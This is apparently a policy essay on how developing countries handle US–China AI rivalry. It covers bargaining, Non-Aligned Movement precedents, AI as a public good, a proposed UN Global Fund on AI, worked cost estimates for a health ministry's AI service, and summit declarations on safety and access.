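The two complaints are easier to reconcile if they concern different data. Facebook posts in Portuguese are plentiful, and losing one country's posts would hardly affect a model. Hospital scans from Kenya are rarer and more useful. Aspen Digital mentions a Google tuberculosis detection tool that was more accurate in local healthcare after training on African medical data. A health ministry with data like that can ask for something in return, such as free use of the finished tool.

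The South Centre wants governments to treat training data as a "sovereign resource", like oil. The comparison is imperfect because one company can use a dataset without leaving less for others. A country that restricts access to its data may also end up with worse AI in its own languages, and it is unclear whether the people whose data is used would receive any of the money. Contracts that trade access for specific benefits seem more promising than general state ownership.

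Labour is harder to bargain over because companies can move the work. If Kenya required higher pay and counselling for data labellers, an employer could go to Uganda or the Philippines. Shared minimum standards would help, though each government would be tempted to undercut them.

Extraction is a problem of concentrated ownership and would continue even if one of the two powers dropped out of the race. The race framing treats developing countries as future customers, even though many of their people are already part of the industry.

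### Bargaining: the advantage of not choosing

A country that both powers want on their side can bargain with each of them. If it commits to one, the other stops making offers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls these "swing countries".

Developing countries receive many offers of AI support. Chan and Tang cite the research lab AidData, which has found Chinese official grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. The Carnegie Endowment lists other offers for Africa, including a $1 billion fund from the United Arab Emirates for startups. Chen and Sukhatme describe how African countries "mix and match" in farming, using American capital and research partnerships for startups and Chinese partners for infrastructure and training.

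Kazakhstan has gone furthest in refusing to choose, joining Pax Silica in June 2026 and signing the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. But that record came before Kazakhstan joined either group, and its minerals and cheap electricity would attract investors anyway. These figures show that a country can do business with both powers, but they don't establish that refusing to choose got Kazakhstan better terms.

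Developing countries may be losing room to work with both powers. The US State Department told Chan and Tang that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging" in rival initiatives. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* reports that both powers are making it harder to combine parts of the US and Chinese AI stacks.

Much depends on what "substantively" means. Kazakhstan was still in both groups when the State Department made its threat. Other suppliers could also keep the choice open. Dhanani (2026) notes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states are expanding what they offer.

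A bigger limitation is that bargaining works best for countries that have something both powers want. Chen and Sukhatme find that six African countries (Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa) attract a disproportionate share of American and Chinese AI investment. A small, poor country without minerals or a large market has much less to bargain with. A country's leverage also depends on which power it is bargaining with. Chan thinks Beijing needs to court third countries because Washington already has a network of allies, which suggests that a threat to walk away would worry Beijing more.

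### Earlier attempts

#### The Non-Aligned Movement

Developing countries also resisted a two-power framing during the Cold War. The founders of the Non-Aligned Movement, including Tito of Yugoslavia, Nehru of India and Nasser of Egypt, wanted to stay out of military blocs, end colonial rule and reduce the danger of nuclear war.

Non-alignment sometimes helped countries get aid from both Cold War blocs. In the 1950s, India built three steelworks with help from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain. When opposition in the US Congress ended India's hopes of American money for a fourth, at Bokaro, the Soviet Union funded it instead. This is better evidence for the bargaining argument than anything yet available on AI.

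Egypt's experience was more mixed. The United States withdrew its offer to help fund the Aswan High Dam in 1956, partly because Egypt had bought weapons from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union financed the dam instead, and Egypt came to rely on it for loans and arms.

The Non-Aligned Movement fell short because it had no way to make its members act together. India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. At the 1979 summit in Cuba, Fidel Castro wanted the movement to treat the Soviet bloc as its natural ally, but Tito resisted.

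#### The New International Economic Order

In the 1970s, the Group of 77 campaigned for a New International Economic Order. The group wanted higher and steadier prices for raw materials, control over natural resources, rules for multinational companies, easier access to technology, and more influence in the International Monetary Fund and World Bank. Oil exporters had just quadrupled the price of oil, which made rich countries pay attention. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for the new order in May 1974.

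The declaration wasn't binding, and rich countries refused to carry out most of it. Higher oil prices also hurt the many developing countries that had to import oil, which weakened unity among developing countries. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, governments that urgently needed loans lacked the leverage to make demands. Talks on a code for technology transfer ended in 1985 without agreement.

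The South Centre's call for mandatory technology transfer revives that last demand and faces the same obstacle, since the countries with the technology can refuse. In AI, developing countries also lack leverage comparable to that of the oil exporters. Some have important minerals, but they compete with each other to sell them.

#### The new information order

A related campaign at UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, sought a New World Information and Communication Order. A few Western news agencies supplied most international news, and developing countries wanted more balanced coverage and help for their own media. In 1980, a commission led by the Irish diplomat Seán MacBride backed many of these aims.

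Western governments and newspapers feared that the campaign would give states an excuse to control journalists, and Soviet support for it made them more suspicious. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain left a year later, though both also had other complaints. UNESCO then dropped the idea.

The complaint about concentration was fair, but it became linked to censorship, and the same could happen with AI. When governments ask for "sovereign" control over data or "information integrity" online, as the South Centre and the Group of 77 do, they need to explain how they will protect citizens from the state. Otherwise, countries that would lose from sharing technology have an easy reason to refuse.

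### Describing power and deciding who has a say

The hardest objection to all five arguments is that the two-power framing may be accurate. Even the UN's scientific panel finds that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026).

The two-power framing is hard to dispute as a description of the frontier, and developing countries' own complaints depend on it. But it doesn't settle who should have a say in governing AI. That would require a principle such as "those who build a technology should make its rules", which few people accept in other fields. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, but nearly every country helps to set aviation standards through a UN agency.

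There are better grounds for having a say in AI governance. One is being affected by AI, which would include everyone if advanced AI could cause a global disaster. Another is contributing to AI development, as Kenya does through its data labellers. A third is having to carry out the rules, since an agreement on reporting AI accidents won't work in Indonesia unless Indonesian officials apply it.

Power still affects what countries can achieve by taking part in AI governance. They can't easily keep an AI model out of their territory the way they can refuse landing rights to an unsafe aircraft, and a limit on training frontier models would do little if the United States and China rejected it. That is a good reason to include both powers in negotiations, but it doesn't justify excluding other countries. Many other decisions don't need American or Chinese consent, such as what a Kenyan hospital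 requires from an AI supplier or how Brazil protects medical records.

The framing can also influence the situation it describes. Schoemaker argues that countries face a "menu of blocs", presented as though picking one were their only choice. A minister who believes this will compare Pax Silica with WAICO, and may never consider whether a small open model on a local server would meet the country's needs.

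## AI as a public good: what the claim means and whether it holds

Many governments that dislike the race framing want AI to be a public good. Economists define that term exactly, while diplomats use it much more loosely. By the economists' definition, some parts of AI are already public goods, but the expensive parts, chips and electricity, cannot be. This matters to whoever pays, because a public good has to be funded only once, while computing time costs money again for every user.

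### The economic definition

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the idea of a public good in 1954. He described goods that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, which economists call non-rival. Richard Musgrave and others later added that a public good must also be non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily stop people from using it. A lighthouse is the usual example, because every passing ship can see the light and one more ship doesn't dim it.

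Markets tend to produce too little of a public good. Suppose a collection of recorded Hausa speech would cost $1 million to make and be worth $300,000 to each of five West African governments. Together they value it at $1.5 million, so it is worth making. But no government would spend $1 million for a $300,000 benefit, and each would rather wait for the others to pay and then use the recordings for free.

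Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good to make. With *n* users, the collection should grow until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where MB is the benefit each user gets from one more hour of recordings and MC is the cost of that hour. With an ordinary good, such as a chip, only the buyer benefits, so the buyer's benefit alone has to cover the cost.

### Related terms

A club good is non-rival but excludable, like satellite television. A commons is rival but hard to exclude people from. In an ocean fishery, for example, it's hard to keep boats out, but every fish one boat catches is gone for the rest. People now also use "commons" for anything a community manages together, including data.

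A global public good is one whose benefits cross borders, such as the eradication of smallpox. "Digital public good" is closer to a quality label. The UN's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation applies it to open software, data, AI models, standards and content that respect privacy law, do no harm and help to meet the UN's development goals. An economist would call a free chess program a public good, but it would probably not qualify as a digital public good under the UN's definition.

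The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind", a legal principle under which no country can own them and an international authority has to share the benefits of mining them. The principle works for resources nobody has claimed yet, but AI models already belong to the companies that built them. Applying it to AI would mean taking those companies' property, which goes well beyond what the Group of 77 or China has asked for.

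China prefers the term "international public good". Its 2025 action plan, as translated in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Yet the plan also asks governments to respect patents and software copyrights, supports the "orderly trading of training data", and offers an open flow only of "non-sensitive technical resources". Patents and copyrights let their owners exclude others, so China can't mean that AI is non-excludable. It seems to mean that every country ought to benefit from AI.

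*An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), from the Digital Cooperation Fund, a small UN fund, uses the term "global public goods" more precisely. It applies the term to three sets of guidance on digital public services, which other governments can reuse without depleting them. The South Centre made its whole case in Geneva without using the phrase.

### Which parts of AI pass the test

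AI is too many different things to get a single answer.

| Part of AI | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep people out? | Type of good | What policy could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | No | Public good | Fund more of it |
| Open weights | No | Not after release | Public good once released | Pay for further releases |
| Closed models | Each answer uses up computing time, though copying the model would not | Yes | Mostly a club good | Buy a model and release it |
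| Chips and computing time | Yes | Yes | Private good | Subsidise or share them |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Private good | Subsidise it or build more |
| Local-language data | No | Until publication | Club good, then public good | Pay for it and publish it |
| Safety knowledge | No | Until publication | Club good, then public good | Publish it, except details that help attackers |

Releasing a model's weights makes that model a public good, but doesn't commit the developer to releasing the next one. Another million people could download Kimi K3 without reducing its availability to others, but Moonshot could decide not to release the weights of its next Kimi model.

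A government could also turn a closed model into a public good by paying its owner to release it. The French state did something similar in 1839, when it gave Louis Daguerre a pension for his method of making photographs and then published the method, though Daguerre had already arranged a patent in England. A year-old AI model might be quite cheap to buy this way, since its developer has usually replaced it by then.

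No policy can make chips or electricity a public good, because one person's use leaves less for others. A chip in use for a patient in Kenya can't be used at the same moment for a patient in Brazil. Similarly, a published vaccine formula is a public good, but each dose can go to only one person. Governments can still provide computing publicly, as many do with hospital beds, but they then have to decide who gets it and keep paying for it.

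Local-language test questions are slightly rival, because training a model on them makes them less useful for testing it. A health ministry, for example, needs questions written by native speakers to find out whether a model gives safe advice in Hausa. If the ministry publishes them, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the model will then do well on the test without being any safer. A regional body could publish some of the questions and keep the rest for its own checks.

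Safety has the strongest claim on the list to be a global public good. A lower risk of an AI disaster that crosses borders protects every country, including those that contributed nothing to reducing it. Each country is therefore tempted to rely on the others' contributions.

### The argument for paying collectively

The most expensive parts of AI are private goods, so calling AI a public good doesn't by itself show that rich countries or companies should pay for poor countries' access. Supporters of collective funding need a longer argument, and some of its steps are weaker than others.

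The case for AI as a public good begins with the claim that AI can speed up development. The UN's scientific panel on AI examined this claim in November 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's findings that AI built for specific tasks in health and farming has brought documented benefits, but that access to AI doesn't ensure that a country gains from it. Models do substantially worse in many under-represented languages, and in some of them users can get around the safety protections more easily. The findings are good evidence for particular tools that have been adapted and tested, but much weaker evidence for giving everyone a chatbot.

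The argument also depends on markets supplying too little AI. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres, sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0 ("AI nascent") to tier 4 ("AI developers"). It finds that expected returns in the lowest two tiers are often too low to attract enough private investment.

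The Hausa recordings pose a public-good problem because a company can't charge everyone who benefits from them. A separate problem is that many people in these countries are too poor to be profitable customers. Giving people cash would help with poverty but would do little to fund the recordings, because people with more money would still wait for somebody else to pay.

Markets also supply more than this part of the argument suggests. People with a phone and a connection can often use a chatbot for free, and Chinese labs give away models that were very expensive to train. Companies are much less likely to provide what makes those models useful in a poor country, such as data in its languages, independent tests, and officials who know what to buy.

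Guterres argues that those who can supply AI have a reason to pay, because neglected regions will become new markets. The gains may be spread too widely for any one company to invest alone, which could explain why companies aren't already doing so. If Google trains engineers in Malawi, their employers may buy from Alibaba, so each company would rather let a competitor do the training. That is a reasonable argument for pooling the money, but it is hard to reconcile with Guterres's view that returns in these countries are low, unless companies are willing to wait a long time.

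Others argue that the suppliers have obligations. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) describes two networks of campaign groups that want to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. This principle, which comes from environmental agreements, holds that all countries share a duty but that richer ones should do more because they did more to cause the problem. Emissions give a rough measure of each country's responsibility for climate change, but AI has no such measure, so it's hard to see how anyone would calculate each country's share.

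Some governments base the debt on minerals. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister wanted more mineral processing in Africa (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). These demands are fair, but they are mostly about mining contracts and factories, which a fund for AI training would not change.

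Even if all of this is right, governments may have better uses for the money than a fund for AI, such as vaccines or roads. Official aid has also contracted sharply, as Franczak and Abrar (2026) report in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, and Guterres warned in January that the UN was at risk of "imminent financial collapse". He still argues that cutting back on AI now would be short-sighted, given how much AI will affect economies for decades.

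Collective funding makes most sense for things that many countries would use but none would buy alone, like the Hausa recordings. The case is weaker for a data centre in one country, because a development bank could finance it with a loan if there were enough customers.

### Objections

Companies spend billions on frontier models because they expect to charge for them. If governments forced them to share, they would probably invest less, and the models poor countries received would be fewer and worse. This is a strong objection to compulsory sharing, but it doesn't apply to a fund that pays for what it gets, which could even give companies a new reason to invest. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries at an agreed price, which made it worthwhile for manufacturers to expand production. Donors could make a similar promise to buy speech recognition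 that works in twenty African languages.

Misuse is a harder problem because, by definition, nobody can be excluded from using a public good. A model that is open to every clinic is also open to fraudsters. But this objection applies mainly to highly capable models. Criminals have little use for a set of cassava photographs or a course for hospital managers, and poor countries are short of such resources.

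The provider may also gain more from the arrangement than the country does. The United Nations suggests that companies could provide cheap or at-cost services in return for access to "emerging markets and talent pools". A company that gives a ministry free computing credits may gain a customer, because by the time the credits run out, the ministry's software may work only with that company's cloud. Open models don't remove the risk, because they often depend on proprietary systems for hosting, as the campaign groups point out in Lean's account.

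Cai and Guan recommend that cooperation agreements include clauses against lock-in, but a ministry couldn't use the right to switch if it lacked the staff to do so.

### What an AI service costs a ministry

Suppose a health ministry runs a text service that answers 10 million questions a year. If each exchange uses 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and companies charge for, the service uses 10 billion tokens a year. The ministry would pay $10,000 a year for an open-weight model priced at $1 per million tokens, or $100,000 for a closed model priced at $10 per million.

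The table compares those bills with other costs. The token prices, rents and salaries are round numbers chosen for illustration. The last row is based on the UN's estimate that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Its figure is $1 billion spread over four years and all 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, so the real figure is probably higher.

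| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens at $1 per million | $10,000 |
| 10 billion tokens at $10 per million | $100,000 |
| One H100 at $2 an hour, enough for a small open model | $17,520 |
| 18 H100s at $2 an hour, the minimum to hold Kimi K3 | $315,360 |
| Five technical staff at $20,000 each | $100,000 |
| Basic national AI capacity for one country, lowest estimate | $2.7 million |

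With the cheap model, the ministry would spend ten times as much on five staff as on the model's answers. Even the expensive model costs under 4% of the lowest estimate for basic national capacity. That estimate covers a whole country, though, and 27 services like this one would cost as much.

If the model reads the relevant medical guidelines before each answer, 10,000 tokens per question would be more realistic, and the bills would rise to $100,000 and $1 million. Many models also break languages such as Amharic into several times as many tokens as English, so the same advice costs more in Ethiopia than in Britain. A poor country's health ministry might well be able to afford $100,000, but it would have to think very hard about spending $1 million, so the choice of model would matter a great deal.

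Mobile data is a small expense by comparison. If each exchange used 100 kilobytes, a year of traffic would come to 1,000 gigabytes, or $5,000 at $5 a gigabyte. Access is the main problem, because nearly three-quarters of people in low-income countries are offline. A cheaper model would not help them, since they need a network, a phone and somewhere to charge it. The ministry could reach some of them through nurses who use the service on their behalf.

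Initial testing is also cheap. If a nurse spends half an hour writing and checking each of 2,000 questions in a local language, the work takes 1,000 hours. At $10 an hour, that costs $10,000, as much as a year of answers from the cheap model. Without the test, the ministry wouldn't know whether those answers were safe. Collecting enough text and speech to improve a model costs much more.

So for a simple service on a cheap model, the price of AI is probably not what keeps people from benefiting. The lack of connectivity, skilled staff and local data is a bigger obstacle. Delegates in Geneva came to a similar view. According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue emphasises moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop and govern it. The South Centre said that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion".

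The table also shows why governments might share computers. Renting 18 H100s to run its own copy of Kimi K3 would cost the ministry over thirty times as much as paying the cheap price per token. The service needs only about 320 tokens a second on average, so most of the hardware's capacity would go unused, and ten ministries could share the same machines. Another option is a small model on a single chip, if it's good enough for the job.

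### The Global Fund on AI

The best-known proposal for collective funding is a Global Fund on AI. A UN advisory body suggested it in September 2024, along with a network of training centres and a framework for sharing data, according to GZERO Media. The fund would collect donations from governments and private groups to "put a floor under the AI divide".

That month, in the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options". Guterres delivered them in July 2025. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* now lists the commitment as completed, because governments had asked for a report and hadn't promised any money.

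The fund Guterres describes would give the poorest countries a minimum of skills, computing, data and models, plus a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries lacked such a strategy. The fund wouldn't try to build frontier models. A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide it, independent experts would assess proposals, and the fund would close once it met its goals.

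The United Nations report has several ideas for raising the money beyond ordinary donations:

- **A contribution from technology companies.** A group of large platforms would voluntarily donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions.
- **AI development bonds.** Donors would make binding pledges over many years, and investors would provide the money up front by buying bonds. Vaccine bonds of this kind nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in their first five years.
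- **Debt swaps.** A creditor would cancel part of a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI.

Even at 0.05%, the company contribution would need $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion. That is about three times the combined 2025 revenue of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The report's precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is less than Guterres wants for AI, and it took nearly two decades even though governments made passengers pay. A voluntary contribution would probably raise less.

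Bonds make money available sooner but don't add to it, since donors still have to pay. The report describes them as particularly suitable for data centres, but that seems the wrong use. AI chips go out of date within a few years, while the pledges behind Gavi's bonds run for ten to twenty years, so donors could be paying for the chips long after anyone had stopped using them. Training and language data would hold their value better.

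Debt swaps have a different weakness. The debtor government has to fund the AI spending from its own budget, so it gains little if it was never going to repay the debt.

The report also suggests paying countries by results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and can count results such as patients treated. AI capacity is harder to measure. If the milestone is a national strategy, a government can hire consultants to write one, and the United Nations notes that many countries with strategies have no clear plan for carrying them out.

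#### Money so far

In September 2025, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations on the fund, according to the United Nations. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", UN India reports. In July, Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that he would soon present recommendations. The fund was still a proposal in late September, when Congo's prime minister told the General Assembly she supported it.

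The money that donors have committed is for a separate UN fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, which began in 2023 and had $8.6 million in total commitments by March 2026. That is under 0.3% of the Global Fund's target, and it also has to pay for work on digital identity systems, open-source software and cities. The fund's listed donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Gates Foundation, but not the United States or China.

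A summit in Rwanda in April 2025 resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. The United Nations warns that several recent announcements lack a clear source of funding. It also calculates that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the existing schemes, even if the African fund covered the entire continent.

The most recent promise, the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* from the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, includes no funding. Its signatories recognise that developing countries need finance, data and computing capacity to use AI against climate change, but they also affirm that the pledge's objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations".

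The training centres are further along than the fund because governments can join with institutions they already have. The network began work in Geneva in July 2026. More than 20 countries had nominated centres by the middle of that month, and Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) names one at Fudan University in Shanghai among the founding members. The network is useful, though a centre that its government pays for will tend to teach that government's approach to AI.

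### Shared public computing

The campaign groups behind the joint statement want a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility with a central hub and a network of research centres that researchers from developing countries could use. The original CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Its members pay according to their national income and share machines that none of them would have built alone.

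The comparison with CERN works well for its discoveries, which are public goods because CERN publishes them. But time on its machines is scarce, and committees decide which experiments get it. A CERN for AI would need the same kind of committee, and the choices would be harder, because physicists compete with other physicists for CERN's machines, while a shared AI centre might have to choose between a Nigerian hospital, a Peruvian university and a start-up in Dhaka.

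It would also be small by the industry's standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger cost about $79,000 for each H100-equivalent. At that price, the Global Fund's entire $3 billion would buy about 38,000 of them, or roughly 0.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is too little to compete with Google, but on paper it would be enough to give tens of thousands of services like the ministry's a chip each. Electricity would cost extra, and the chips would need replacing within a few years.

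Less ambitious versions may be easier to start. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes linking regional centres, shared computing and multilingual datasets, funded by a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. Chatham House favours "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool what they have. It mentions an African "AI factory" initiative that charges in local currencies. This helps ministries with fixed budgets, because their cloud bills would otherwise rise whenever their currency fell against the dollar.

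### Technology transfer

At the General Assembly, Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The South Centre wants governments to make transfer mandatory and combine it with technical assistance.

Treating AI as a public good would involve sharing several things, some much harder to transfer than others. Companies could release model weights within hours, and for open models they already have. Sharing patented technology requires a licence. Chip manufacturing is close to impossible to transfer, because it depends on thousands of specialised suppliers and on experience that nobody has written down. Even China, with far more money and engineers than any other developing country, is struggling to reproduce it.

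World Trade Organization rules already oblige rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries, which have complained for years that little gets transferred. A government can order a company to license a patent, but it can't easily order engineers to teach well, and it will find it hard to get secrets from a company that would rather leave the market than share them. The talks that collapsed in 1985 suggest that rich countries wouldn't agree to force their companies anyway.

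Know-how moves more readily with people. An engineer from Dhaka who spends two years in a foreign lab can bring home skills that no licence contains, but she may not return. Guterres's report suggests incentives for graduates to stay and programmes that bring in experts from the diaspora. China's action plan also encourages, but does not oblige, leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories and training.

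### Data as a sovereign resource

The South Centre's call to treat training data as a sovereign resource conflicts with its other requests. The South Centre wants countries that have open-source AI and knowledge to share them, but it also wants to make developing countries' own data easier to withhold. That would give each country something to trade, but if every government in West Africa kept its Hausa recordings to itself, each would have a much smaller dataset than they could build together.

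A government can avoid some of this by controlling access to sensitive data, such as patient scans, and freely sharing data that is less sensitive. Recordings of volunteers reading the news in Hausa, for example, are more useful to Hausa speakers if everyone has them, including Google and Alibaba.

The campaign groups disagree with the South Centre about who should control data. The groups want communities to have rights over how their non-personal data is used, with safeguards for collective privacy. A state that owns the data on a minority's language could sell it without asking the people who speak it. Community control would prevent that, but a developer would have to find out who speaks for the community, and there may be no good answer for a language with tens of millions of speakers in several countries.

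## Safety first, competition first or development first

Governments that agree to share AI more widely still have to decide how much testing a model needs first. Suppose a lab has finished an open-weight model that is good at both diagnosing skin diseases and breaking into computers. A safety-first government would want independent testers to examine it before anyone could download it. A competition-first government would let the lab release it before a foreign rival took its customers, and would deal with any harm later. A development-first government would ask whether nurses in Malawi could use the model, and would pay for internet access, training and a test of the model in Chichewa.

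| Approach | What comes first | Trusted decision-makers | Most feared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-first | Tests and limits on dangerous capabilities | Independent testers and regulators | Releasing something harmful that nobody can take back |
| Competitive-ecosystem | Growth of companies, models and exports | Companies and their customers | Blocking something useful, or losing the market to a rival |
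| Development-first | Access, skills, infrastructure and finance for poorer countries | Those countries' governments and the UN | Benefits that never reach most people |

All three groups want safe and useful AI, but they disagree about what to do first and which mistake would be worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may get stuck with useless rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

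### Mixed cases

Few governments or companies fit neatly into one row of the table.

The United States promotes AI exports and also wants to see powerful models before their release. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to adopt a voluntary pre-release review framework by 1 August and to develop a classified process for benchmarking models. According to Lawfare, agencies could get access up to 30 days before release under the order. American security agencies are trusted to make the decisions, and if they keep the results classified, a Kenyan health ministry that buys an exported model won't know what they found. American policy is therefore better described as competition-first with an exception for national security than as safety-first. That exception seriously affected Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

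China requires companies to get approval before release, yet it encourages them to give models away. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public in mainland China have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The assessment covers political content as well as ordinary dangers. The rules do not protect someone in Lagos who downloads the same model. Beijing is cautious at home, partly because it fears political unrest, and competes for users abroad. Neither country's checks are meant mainly to protect foreign users.

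Moonshot tried to combine safety with openness in Kimi K3.1 Pro by filtering the training data before releasing the weights. The Next Web reported in October that removing cyberattack material had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the filtering took away only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because a model that writes good software also learns much of what it needs to attack software.

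This was still a sensible precaution. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful training data was ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. The precaution also didn't make users wait for outside approval. But Moonshot made the decision alone, and the next lab may choose differently.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The main series of international AI summits began with safety and has moved towards access and investment.

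| Summit | On safety | On access | Who endorsed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Warns of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promises joint work on the risks | Welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Plans work on thresholds for severe risks | Makes inclusivity a goal alongside safety and innovation | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
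| Paris, February 2025 | Wants AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy | Makes reducing digital divides a priority | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Recognises the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry | Takes note of a voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US and China |

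The Bletchley Declaration covered more than safety, and its signatories included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. But development was a side issue at Bletchley and had become the main subject by the New Delhi summit.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement for different reasons. Vice President Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

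The loss for safety was smaller than the change in wording makes it look, because none of the four texts requires a government to test or stop anything. The bodies and promises that came out of the early summits have mattered more. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the report that Bengio chairs, and Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute around the same time. In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025.

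### The New Delhi Declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration, which has seven pillars, or "Chakras". Most of them come with a new voluntary project:

- **Human capital:** principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development.
- **Access for social empowerment:** a platform for sharing what has worked.
- **Trustworthy AI:** the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.
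- **Energy efficiency:** principles for efficient AI and a guide to resilient infrastructure.
- **Science:** a network of research institutions that pool their AI capabilities.
- **Democratising AI resources:** a charter on wider access to the basic resources for AI.
- **Economic growth and social good:** the Global AI Impact Commons, which helps countries copy successful uses of AI.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages, and governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" these projects. They promise no money or computing power and set no deadlines. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. The section on trust refers instead to "security" and to policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

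The list of endorsers is odd for a declaration about including everyone. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on it, compared with all 27 members of the European Union. Nigeria and South Africa are missing. Some governments may have had no delegation in New Delhi or may simply not have replied in time, so their absence isn't proof that they objected. (The list also grew: Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted 88 endorsers and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* counted 91, while the ministry's list has 92.)

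It was the first main summit text since Bletchley to have both American and Chinese support. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit. A less hopeful explanation is that the US gave up nothing by signing and was also courting India, which joined Pax Silica that week. Both explanations could be true, and the text requires too little of its signatories for us to tell which matters more.

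Companies made more specific promises in New Delhi than governments did. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Nolan describes, leading AI developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was glad there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with great urgency in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

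### Why safety rules can look like a barrier

The economist Ha-Joon Chang argued in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to grow, then told poorer ones not to. Safety-first AI rules can look similar, because American and Chinese labs built their models when there were few rules, often using text they had collected without permission. A country starting now might need a licence, an approved testing laboratory and a team of lawyers.

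India has objected to this kind of arrangement before. It refused to sign the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from acquiring them. In return, the treaty offered those members benefits such as access to peaceful nuclear technology, whereas proposals for licensing AI often offer poorer countries nothing.

Another complaint is about whose dangers count as "safety". The International AI Safety Report 2026 focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops the previous edition's treatment of bias, privacy and environmental damage. The narrower scope was partly meant to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel, and it is defensible in a report that is already long, but it leaves out several of the harms that developing countries raise most often.

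However, the same report is hard to dismiss as a rich countries' project. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all nominated experts to its advisory panel, as did China. The United States is not on the published list of nominating countries. In one of the report's forewords, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties safety in the Global South to "inclusion" and "institutional readiness" and calls for fair access to computing and data.

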